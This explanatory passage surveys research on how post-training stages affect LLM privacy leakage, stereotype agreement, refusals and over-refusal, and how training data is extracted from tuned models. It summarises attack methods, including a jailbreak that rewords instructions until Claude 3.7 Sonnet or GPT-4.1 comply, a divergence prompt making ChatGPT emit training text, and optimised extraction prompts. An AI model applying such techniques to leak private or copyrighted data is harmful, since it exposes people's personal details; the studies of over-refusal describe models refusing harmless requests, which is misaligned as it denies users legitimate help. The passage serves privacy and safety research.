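$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

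The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one response scores one point higher than another, the reward model gives a 73% chance that people would prefer it. Li and colleagues used a ready-made reward model that ranked 69% of unseen pairs correctly, so it was a fairly rough predictor of people's preferences.

The language model then writes its own responses to the prompts, and PPO adjusts its weights to increase

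$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the supervised model loses only 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23 points. They also included a third term, which keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

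DPO works directly on the stored pairs, with no freshly written responses, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

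As with supervised tuning, the effect on privacy depends on the data. If people usually preferred the response that answered the question, both methods make the model more likely to answer, even when a user asks for somebody's phone number.

### What changed at each stage

The table shows Li and colleagues' results, averaged over the four models and both preference methods. The percentages are relative changes, so a 12% rise would increase a leakage rate from 50% to 56%.

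| Measure | Change from base model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of private details | Up 12% | Preference training |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Supervised tuning |
| Accuracy on a truthfulness test | Down 25% | Supervised tuning |
| Failure to recognise immoral acts | Down 31% | Both |
| Toxic language | No clear change | Small rise in supervised tuning, then a fall |

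Li and colleagues' privacy test is fairer than the one Mo and colleagues used, because the prompt marks the details as private, so a model that reveals them disobeys a clear instruction. Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons that favoured helpful responses made the models more willing to comply with the user's latest request without improving their understanding of why privacy matters.

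The score counts only leaks, so preference training may also have just made the models better at answering questions. The effect is modest, and the models are small. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models, but only because earlier work found that size alone does not make models more trustworthy on these measures.

The models agreed with fewer than 40% of the stereotyped statements before tuning and more than 80% after preference training. Li and colleagues attribute this to a learned tendency to agree with whatever users claim. Agreeing with a user and disclosing a phone number both look like excessive compliance, but one appeared mainly in supervised tuning and the other mainly in preference training. A single "obedience" effect of tuning would not obviously produce that difference.

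Supervised tuning and preference training can have opposite effects on toxic language. Li and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over the training data and found that 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the toxic ones. Preference training also uses the rejected responses, which are toxic more often, and so pushes the model away from toxicity. This is consistent with *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), which describes supervised tuning as making behaviours available and preference training as adjusting how the model ranks them.

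### Refusals gained and partly lost

More recent measurements cover refusals of harmful requests rather than privacy. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B that the Allen Institute for AI had released from several stages of training. One training branch produces an ordinary assistant (Instruct), and another produces a model that reasons at length before answering (Think). Both branches use supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of final answers that a judge model classified as unsafe on two collections of harmful requests.

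| OLMo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Almost all of the drop in the unsafe rate came with supervised tuning. The Allen Institute included safety prompts in the supervised data for its earlier OLMo 2 models. If it did the same for these models, the drop is probably due more to those examples than to instruction tuning in general. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct version had been after supervised tuning.

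The institute also released versions of OLMo 3 that went through reinforcement learning without supervised tuning. On SORRY-Bench, their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for a version trained on instruction following to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so the first figure is some evidence against the idea that learning to follow instructions makes a model less safe. However, the judge counted a response as unsafe only if it gave substantive help with a harmful request, so poor answers may account for some of the difference.

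*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that DPO weakened refusals, and that the extent depended on the data a model had seen at the end of pretraining. The experiment compared two versions of a model, one given ordinary web text at that stage and the other safety-related text. After supervised tuning, the version with safety-related text refused slightly less often overall. Both then went through the same DPO stage on a public preference dataset. The web-text version lost refusals faster and ended up refusing less, so refusal rates measured after supervised tuning would have wrongly suggested that it was the more cautious model.

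Li and colleagues, Latif and colleagues and *Similar Models Learn Differently* used different models and data, but all found that at least one problem got worse during the preference stage. The most likely reason is that general-purpose preference data mostly reward helpful answers. Preference pairs that favour refusal should have the opposite effect, so the worsening is due more to the data than to DPO or PPO.

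*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that testing a single sequence of training stages cannot fully separate one stage's effect from the effects of earlier stages. That study compared five training paths, including two that applied DPO and reinforcement learning in opposite orders. None of the experiments described here made such a comparison for privacy leakage. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds were vulnerable to different attacks, so a small change between two checkpoints from one training run may not recur in another.

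### Adding refusals, and refusing too much

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* offers cleaner evidence about refusal examples because it kept the base model and the ordinary instructions fixed and varied only the number of safety examples. The researchers took 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures.

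A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made all three models substantially safer. One of them was Falcon, which Mo and colleagues had found was easier to attack after its developer's own tuning. The same family can evidently become safer during instruction tuning if the data contain refusals. The researchers note that refusals can also get in by accident, because models trained on people's shared ChatGPT conversations pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals. A dataset without a safety label may therefore still make a model more cautious.

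Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The researchers measured this with 50 safe prompts, so each refusal added two percentage points to the rate. One of their two automatic measures of harm often scored helpful answers as harmful, which would favour a model that refused a lot. The test sets covered crime, hate speech, controversial claims and physical danger, but not private information, so the benefit for privacy is an extrapolation.

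According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models refuse harmless requests because they learn to associate refusal with the harmless wording in refusal examples as well as with the harmful part. For example, a model might learn to refuse any request that mentions killing because nearly every such request in its safety data ended in a refusal. The paper proposes accounting for these harmless cues during safety training, and reports a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering ordinary questions.

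*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training. The probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. The paper's explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to other prompts, by an amount that depends on how similarly the model represents them internally. Toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic stayed similar by this measure throughout training, so refusals learned for the toxic prompts spread to the harmless ones.

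More training does not necessarily improve the trade-off between safety and needless refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found no improvement from supervised tuning with extra compute or with different harmful prompts. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect. Because of this trade-off, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures needless refusals and harmful compliance together across many models. Privacy tests should likewise measure both leaks and needless refusals, because an assistant that declines every question containing a name would leak nothing but could not help a user look up a contact.

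### Training models to reason

Many developers now add training that teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models trained this way with five instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes. Some of the ten learned from worked examples of reasoning, some through reinforcement learning, and some by distillation, which is training on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

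In the privacy test, each prompt gave personal details of five people and asked for one person's details. The table shows how often each model disclosed them. Each reasoning model is indented under the instruction-tuned model that served as its baseline.

| Model | Reasoning training | Asked directly | After examples of disclosure | After examples of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct** | None | 97.22% | 96.33% | 42.17% |
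| – DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 77.17% | 50.50% | 6.44% |
| – s1.1-1.5B | Worked examples | 95.00% | 77.56% | 88.00% |
| – R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 70.72% | 40.00% | 4.56% |
| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct** | None | 90.11% | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| – Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Reinforcement learning | 97.22% | 97.28% | 34.61% |
| – Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Reinforcement learning | 91.11% | 96.06% | 0.89% |
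| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | None | 76.61% | 95.67% | 9.89% |
| – s1.1-7B | Worked examples | 97.67% | 88.33% | 84.67% |
| – R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 88.72% | 48.61% | 12.06% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | None | 84.11% | 97.44% | 17.00% |
| – R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 83.72% | 39.56% | 2.17% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct** | None | 83.44% | 96.78% | 42.72% |
| – s1.1-14B | Worked examples | 97.28% | 98.61% | 75.50% |
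| – R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 82.72% | 70.61% | 1.67% |

The direct question has the same flaw as the test by Mo and colleagues, because the system prompt describes the model only as a helpful assistant and nothing marks the details as private. The last column is more informative because the examples of refusal show what the user or developer wants.

In that column, the three models trained on worked examples disclosed the details 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% to 43% for their baselines. Examples of refusal sharply reduced leakage in the instruction-tuned models but had much less effect on these three. The three failed because they didn't follow the pattern in the prompt closely enough, whereas researchers had blamed earlier leaks on models following prompts too closely.

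The distilled models leaked less than their baselines after either kind of example, with one small exception at 7B. This may be partly because they were less able to do the task. After examples of disclosure, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B leaked 40% of the time and refused only 7%, so more than half of its responses did neither. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they would not count a phone number in the model's written reasoning as a leak, although anyone running an open model can read that reasoning.

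The paper's summary chart does not show that better reasoning weakens privacy protection. In the chart, privacy protection falls from 77.6% to 17.3% as mathematical ability improves, but the lower figure comes only from the models trained on worked examples. The distilled models scored about 95% on the same measure. The mathematics figures average three 1.5B models that had different kinds of reasoning training, and the one trained on worked examples got worse on a standard set of problems, falling from 49.8% to 42.4%.

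To test jailbreaks, Kini and colleagues reused the moral-judgement test and the five jailbreak instructions from *DecodingTrust*. The acceptance rates below appear to leave out refusals.

| Model | Immoral acts accepted | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct** | 39.14% | 0.00% |
| – DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.76% | 33.00% |
| – s1.1-1.5B | 0.00% | 99.48% |
| – R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32.36% | 41.48% |
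| **Qwen3-4B-Instruct** | 3.58% | 0.00% |
| – Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.65% | 3.84% |
| – Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 28.94% | 1.14% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.32% | 0.00% |
| – s1.1-7B | 86.86% | 72.14% |
| – R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37.79% | 10.96% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 50.67% | 2.30% |
| – R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.39% | 15.60% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct** | 42.53% | 0.40% |
| – s1.1-14B | 69.53% | 62.62% |
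| – R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 27.68% | 17.38% |

Six of the ten reasoning models accepted more immoral acts than their baselines, and four accepted fewer. The two most resistant baselines, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, had the most room to get worse, and all four of their reasoning counterparts did worse. Refusals make some of the figures misleading. If s1.1-7B's 87% acceptance rate covers only the 28% of acts it judged, it accepted about 24% of all acts, which is twice its baseline's rate rather than seven times.

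The same model refused 72% of moral questions even without a jailbreak, but refused a direct request for personal details only 0.11% of the time, so its training did not simply make it more or less cautious. The results were clearer on a separate set of harmful requests, where the distilled models had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for instruction-tuned models.

To explain the losses, Kini and colleagues measured how far each 1.5B reasoning model had drifted from its instruction-tuned baseline. They sampled responses from the reasoning model and compared each response's probability under the two models. The model trained on worked examples drifted furthest, which fits its poor results. But the measure adds up differences over every token, so long chains of reasoning raise it even when the difference at each token is small. Kini and colleagues treat drift as a warning sign rather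 than a proven cause.

Reasoning can also affect safety without a change in the weights. Users can switch the Qwen3 models' reasoning on or off, and Latif and colleagues compared the two settings at four model sizes. With reasoning on, the rate of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4 billion and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. The difference at 8 billion could be due to chance. The weights were identical in each pair, so some of the harm that researchers attribute to reasoning training may come from reasoning before answering.

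## Does tuning remove memorised training data or only hide it?

The training stages described so far change which responses a model is likely to give, but none is designed to delete memorised data. If a tuned model refuses to recite a private email, its weights may still contain the full text. If they do, an attacker who gets round the refusal can read the email, and later training might make it accessible again.

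Most of the evidence suggests that tuning only hides memorised training data. Researchers have recovered thousands of passages of training text from ChatGPT, and almost complete novels from an assistant released in 2025. The evidence is weaker for personal details such as email addresses, because a model can often work these out from the prompt without having memorised them.

### What counts as memorised

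The usual test for memorisation splits a passage of training data into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$, often of 50 tokens each. The model $f$ has memorised the passage if it produces the suffix when given the prefix, so that $f(p)=s$. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call this discoverable memorisation, because the tester needs the training data to find it. Extractable memorisation covers only what an attacker can obtain without access to the training data.

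The two measures can differ a lot. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, with short random snippets of Wikipedia and collected several hundred billion tokens of output. This recovered only about 35% of the memorised passages that the prefix test had found, plus some that it had missed.

Exact matching overlooks near copies, so some researchers measure approximate memorisation with a score called ROUGE-L. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If this series has $L$ words, the true suffix has $m$ and the model's output has $n$, the score is commonly

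$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the true suffix is "the meeting is moved to Tuesday at noon" and the model writes "the meeting has moved to Tuesday at ten". Six words match in order and each text has eight words, so the ROUGE-L score is (2 × 6)/16, or 0.75. The unrelated sentence "we would like to invite you at noon" still scores 0.375 because it shares three words with the suffix in the same order. Longer unrelated texts also share common words, so a ROUGE-L score means little without a comparison score for text that the model never saw.

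### Why a chat model may not continue a text

A chat model shown the first half of a memorised email tends to reply to it instead of continuing it. The email arrives as a user's message, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a reply normally follows that marker. The model may also have learned to refuse requests to recite its training data. Nasr and colleagues identify both obstacles, and neither requires the model to have forgotten anything.

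They showed this on two OpenAI models from 2023. They first got gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind ChatGPT, to emit passages of its training data. They then removed the last 50 tokens from each of the 1,000 longest passages and asked the same model to continue. It reproduced the missing tokens in 3.5% of cases and came close in another 4%. A standard prefix test would therefore have missed more than 90% of these passages, even though the model had already produced them.

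A sister model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75% of the same passages exactly. OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. This tuning evidently did not erase the passages, or even hide them very well, so the conversational format and the refusals probably account for most of the gap between the two models. This is uncertain because OpenAI did not disclose how it trained either model. The test used only passages that had already leaked, so the 75% does not estimate how much either model memorised.

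Nasr and colleagues extracted the passages with an odd but harmless-looking request that made the chat model stop writing conversationally and write like a base model. They needed only the ability to send prompts and read responses. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens also appeared in nine terabytes of web text they had collected. Under ordinary prompting, such copies made up 0.02% of the model's output. The attack raised the rate about 150-fold, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 different passages. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained genuine ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

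That attack is now out of date. It was specific to one model, and Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing. The general finding has held up better. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two attacks that undo a model's alignment to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other proprietary models.

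### Asking instead of continuing

An instruction may test a tuned model's memory better than half a passage does, because the model has been trained to follow instructions. In *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) automated the search for such instructions by using one language model to attack another. They attacked Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, all tuned versions of the first Llama, and the instruct versions of OLMo and Falcon. The three Llama variants had supervised tuning but no preference training, so they come closer than most models to showing the effect of instruction tuning alone.

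Each test passage was 200, 300 or 500 tokens long. The first third served as the prefix and the rest as the hidden suffix. GPT-4 turned the passage into an instruction, such as a request to write a certain piece of code. The attacker model, Zephyr 7B, then wrote 24 rewordings of the instruction, and the victim responded to each. The search kept the best rewording and started again from there, for three rounds in all. With $R$ for ROUGE-L and $M(p)$ for the victim's response to prompt $p$, the score that decided which was best was

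$$O(p)=\alpha\,R(M(p),s)-(1-\alpha)\,R(p,s)$$

The first term rewards overlap between the response and the hidden suffix. The second penalises overlap between the prompt and the suffix, since otherwise the attacker could paste the suffix into the prompt and ask the victim model to repeat it. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms and ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 for the Llama models. For one piece of Java code, the response's overlap rose from 0.096 with the first instruction to 0.490 with the final one, while the prompt's overlap stayed at 0.075. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, this raised the score from about −0.01 to 0.15.

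The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Tulu 7B and its base model, averaged over the three lengths. The passages come from public collections that resemble Llama's training data, because Meta did not release the original data.

| Source of text | Base model, given the prefix | Tulu, given the prefix | Tulu, given an optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | .291 | .274 | .359 |
| ArXiv | .183 | .207 | .237 |
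| Common Crawl | .190 | .170 | .221 |
| C4 (filtered web text) | .203 | .137 | .210 |
| Books | .207 | .172 | .233 |

(The paper's running text gives Tulu's starting score on GitHub as 24.7%, which is the figure for 500-token passages alone.)

With prefix prompts, tuning seems to have reduced Tulu's memorisation of four of the five sources. With optimised prompts, Tulu scores higher than the base model on all five, though only barely on C4. Kassem and colleagues also found that optimised prompts outperformed prefix prompts on OLMo, Falcon, and Llama variants with 13 and 30 billion parameters. Even with prefix prompts, Vicuna, which was tuned on people's ChatGPT conversations, scored higher than the base model on ArXiv and Common Crawl, while Alpaca scored lower on every source.

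The comparison favours the tuned models because the base model in the table was given only a plain prefix. Kassem and colleagues also tried a different optimisation method on the base model, one that uses the model's internals to adjust the prompt, but it raised the GitHub average only to .300. A base model might still respond to another kind of optimised prompt, perhaps one that looked like the top of a web page. Kassem and colleagues warn that their results do not show tuned models to be more vulnerable, and they conclude only that instructions can reveal training text that prefixes miss.

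A bigger problem is that the attack had access to the answer. GPT-4 received the whole passage, including the hidden suffix, before writing the first instruction, and the search scored every response against that suffix. Kassem and colleagues call this setting an empirical upper bound. The penalty discourages copying words but not paraphrasing them, and an accurate description of a passage will lead any competent model to write something similar.

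Kassem and colleagues checked for this using books, some in the training data and some not. The average score was 0.233 for books in the training data and 0.167 for the others. The difference is some evidence of memorisation, but the books outside the training data still scored about 70% as high. Much of the overlap in the table, which has no such control, could also arise without memorisation. This is a particular concern for code, because programs in the same language share a lot of standard wording.

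A real attacker would not have the suffix. Writing the first instruction from the prefix alone worked about as well, but the attacker would also need a way to choose between rewordings without knowing the suffix. Kassem and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt would trigger memorised text. It reached an F1 score of 70%, where guessing between two equally common classes would give about 50%. This score measures how well the classifier predicts, not how much text an attack using it would recover. Kassem and colleagues describe their method as mainly an auditing tool for people who have some of the training data.

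They also tried it on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Optimised prompts produced an overlap of 23.6%, compared with 10.2% for prefixes. The training may therefore have left some of the text in the model, but it is hard to know how much without a score for a model that was never trained on the books.

### Whole books from production models

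Results from 2025 on extracting books are much harder to explain away. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial assistants in August and September 2025. They gave each one the first sentence or two of a book, with part of the text missing, and asked it to continue word for word. If the response was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any other text from the book, until the model refused or reached the end, or the query budget ran out.

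Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so Ahmed and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that randomly changes the instruction until the model complies. They measured success as the share of the book reproduced in nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
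|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

For each model, Ahmed and colleagues report the best of the runs they tried, and the settings differed between models. They say explicitly that the figures do not measure the models' relative risk.

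The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of them could continue even its opening, so general familiarity with novels is not enough to pass the test. A model also could not reproduce 6,000 words of a particular novel by guessing.

GPT-4.1's low figure mostly reflects refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Starting from other chapters could extract different memorised text. A test that ended at the first refusal would have measured how reliably the model refused rather than what it had memorised.

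All four were tuned models with safeguards, so tuning had not removed the memorised books. It is harder to estimate how much tuning had hidden, because the companies do not release the base versions. Newer models, which may have better safeguards, have since replaced all four.

Most of the other books yielded far less, usually under 10%. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, so an average book would probably yield even less.

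### Personal details: memory or a good guess?

A bestselling novel appears in training data many times, in copies and quotations, but most people's phone numbers do not. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *ON THE PRIVACY OF LLMS*, measured the effect of this repetition in seven open base models whose training data included the Enron emails. Across all their experiments, they recovered 26.9% of the email addresses that appeared at least 50 times in the data, but only 0.2% of those that appeared once. The success with famous novels is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone whose address appeared on a single web page.

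Recovered addresses may also not come from memory at all. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models reconstruct much of the reportedly leaked information from cues in the prompt, such as the owner's name. They propose counting a recovery as evidence of memorisation only when the prompt reveals little of the answer, and call this cue-resistant memorisation.

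To apply the rule, they measure how much of the target the prompt already contains. For a target $s$ and a prompt $p$, the cue score is

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest unbroken string found in both}}{\text{length of } s}$$

after removing punctuation, spaces and capitals. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, ignore endings such as ".com", and average the two scores in proportion to length. Take the prompt "The email of Jane Doe is" and the target jane.doe@gmail.com. All seven letters of "janedoe" appear in the prompt, which gives a score of 1. Four of the five letters of "gmail" appear too, inside the word "email", which gives 0.8. The overall score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.8)/12, or about 0.92, so a correct answer would be very weak evidence of memory. The hit rate at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of details that the model recovers among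 cases with a cue score below $\tau$.

Luo and colleagues ran the test in 32 languages, on three multilingual base models with up to 13 billion parameters and public training data. In the first experiment, they gave each model the 100 tokens preceding an email address or phone number. The largest model recovered 527 of about 49,000 email addresses (1.08%) and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score for email addresses was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When they kept only cases with a cue score below 0.5, the recovery rate fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

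In the second experiment, the prompt gave a person's name, sometimes with another contact detail, and asked for their email address or phone number. The models recovered about 0.05% of the email addresses and almost no phone numbers. Roughly 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign was usually just the person's name. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the prompt spelled the name in Latin letters, which is consistent with copying the name from the prompt.

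The low hit rate in cases with weak cues does not rule out memorisation, since a model can memorise an address that is also easy to guess. A better test compares addresses the model saw in training with addresses it did not. Luo and colleagues collected about 16,800 contact records that were absent from the training data and repeated the experiments. At every cue threshold, the hit rates were nearly the same for seen and unseen addresses. If memory had contributed much, the hit rate should have been higher for seen addresses.

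This is strong evidence about these models, but it may not hold for models that are larger or have seen the same text more often. The models also produced few real addresses when asked to list some without names in the prompt, and Luo and colleagues conclude that leakage without cues is negligible.

Makhlouf and colleagues found much more leakage without cues. They prompted GPT-J with a blank email header, which had labels such as "From:" and "To:" but nothing filled in. In 5,000 attempts, the model produced an average of 374 different addresses that appeared in the Enron part of its training data. The prompt named nobody, so the names must have come from the model's weights. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that the model may have built some addresses from a familiar name and the company's usual format. But guessing alone would not easily explain why addresses repeated 50 times or more were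 over 100 times as likely to leak as those seen once.

The difference between the two studies may come from their prompts. A blank header looks like the start of the emails GPT-J was trained on, but little text in a web corpus resembles a request for a list of addresses. Repetition may matter too, since the same Enron addresses recur in signatures and quoted replies.

Makhlouf and colleagues do support Luo and colleagues' claim that earlier counts of leaked details were too high. When they gave a smaller model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, sentences that invited an email address, it wrote 1,632 different strings per run that looked like addresses. Only 27 matched the Enron addresses in its training data. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere, but the model probably made many of them up.

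The objection applies most directly to the Enron test, where Llama 2's base versions leaked and its chat versions almost never did. The 200 tokens before an address often include its owner's name or a colleague's address at the same company. Luo and colleagues repeated a test of this kind on GPT-J and found average cue scores of 0.77 for successes and 0.55 for failures, a smaller gap than in the multilingual models but in the same direction. If many of the base models' successes were guesses, the chat models' near-zero rates mostly show that these models had stopped completing the pattern, and they could still retain whatever they had memorised.

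The same objection applies to the *DecodingTrust* test in which the worked examples shared the target's email domain. It also applies in part to Kassem and colleagues, whose penalty on prompt overlap limits copied words but not hints. It hardly applies to the passages from ChatGPT or the novels, because no short prompt contains enough cues to reconstruct thousands of words.

A leaked address does its owner the same harm whether the model memorised it or guessed it, but the remedies differ. Deleting the address from the training data can prevent recall, but the model could still guess it from a name and a common format. A refusal can block both, as long as the model keeps refusing. Luo and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so it is unclear how much of the drop in leaked addresses after tuning comes from blocked recall and how much from fewer guesses. Running their comparison of seen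 and unseen addresses on a base model and its chat version would help separate the two.

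## Can the instruction-tuning data itself be recovered?

Instruction tuning may hide what a model memorised in pretraining, but it also gives the model new text to memorise. Researchers have recovered some of this text, both from open models and from models that return only their answers. Most of the recovered text was mathematics problems, so it is less clear how often a real user's private details would leak.

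Such details end up in tuning data because companies that run assistants can train on their users' conversations. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text in about 12,000 instructions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out models. The data's publishers had tried to remove every conversation containing PII. Better filters may not solve this, because GPT-4 missed some personal information in more than 20% of documents in a test that Yu and colleagues cite.

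Tuning sets are also small, and developers often train on them several times. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives these as the reasons models memorise tuning data more than pretraining data.

### Was a given record in the training set?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The answer can itself be private, for example if the training set consists of messages from one clinic's patients.

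The basic test relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training texts. With $\mathcal{L}(x)$ for the loss on record $x$ and $\tau$ for a threshold, the attacker guesses that $x$ was in the training set if

$$\mathcal{L}(x)\le\tau$$

If the threshold is 2.0, a record with a loss of 1.6 counts as a member and one with a loss of 2.3 does not. This test can wrongly flag simple or common text, which has a low loss even if the model never saw it. Some attacks therefore compare the loss with that of a second model.

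Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, but even 0.9 can leave an attacker unsure about most individual records. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the attacker accepts one false alarm per 100 non-members, the test catches about 6% of members at an AUC of 0.7 and about 30% at 0.9.

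*MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions. Its method trains a string of artificial tokens that goes in front of the text. The tokens make a tuned model answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the text was in its pretraining data. With a base model, they widen the difference in loss between texts that were in the pretraining data and texts that were not. The table gives average AUCs for this method and three simpler ones.

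| Method | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.641 | 0.612 |
| Min-K% (uses only the least likely tokens) | 0.675 | 0.633 |
| Min-K%++ (a refinement of Min-K%) | 0.775 | 0.596 |
| MIA-Tuner | 0.980 | 0.971 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the simpler methods do worse on tuned models because tuning makes a model forget some of its pretraining data, and that their method reactivates those memories. But their benchmark makes this hard to judge. The members were Wikipedia articles about events, written before 2017, and the non-members covered events after 1 March 2024. A detector could score well just by recognising recent events, especially if it learns from labelled examples, as MIA-Tuner does. On Llama 2, MIA-Tuner needed only 60 examples to score above 0.95.

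*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that apparent success on pretraining data often comes from such differences between the two groups. Results for the base model Pythia 6.9B are consistent with this. The loss test scored 0.714 on Fu and colleagues' dated articles, but 0.505 in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues, 2024), which drew members and non-members from the same collection of court opinions.

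MIA-Tuner targets pretraining data, so even a sound benchmark of it would not show how exposed the tuning data are. *Beyond Data Privacy* and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* both report that attacks on tuning data work much better than attacks on pretraining data.

### Extracting records with many queries

An attacker who has no candidate record to test must get the model to produce one. A single query is a poor measure of how often this works. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron corpus from GPT-J, first with one query per person and then with hundreds. They repeated the attacks after training GPT-J further on Enron emails.

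| What the attacker supplies | GPT-J, one query | GPT-J, many queries | Further trained, one query | Further trained, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that preceded the address | 15.6% | 39.0% | 49.6% | 73.1% |
| The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| The name and other people's addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% | 27.9% | 60.4% |

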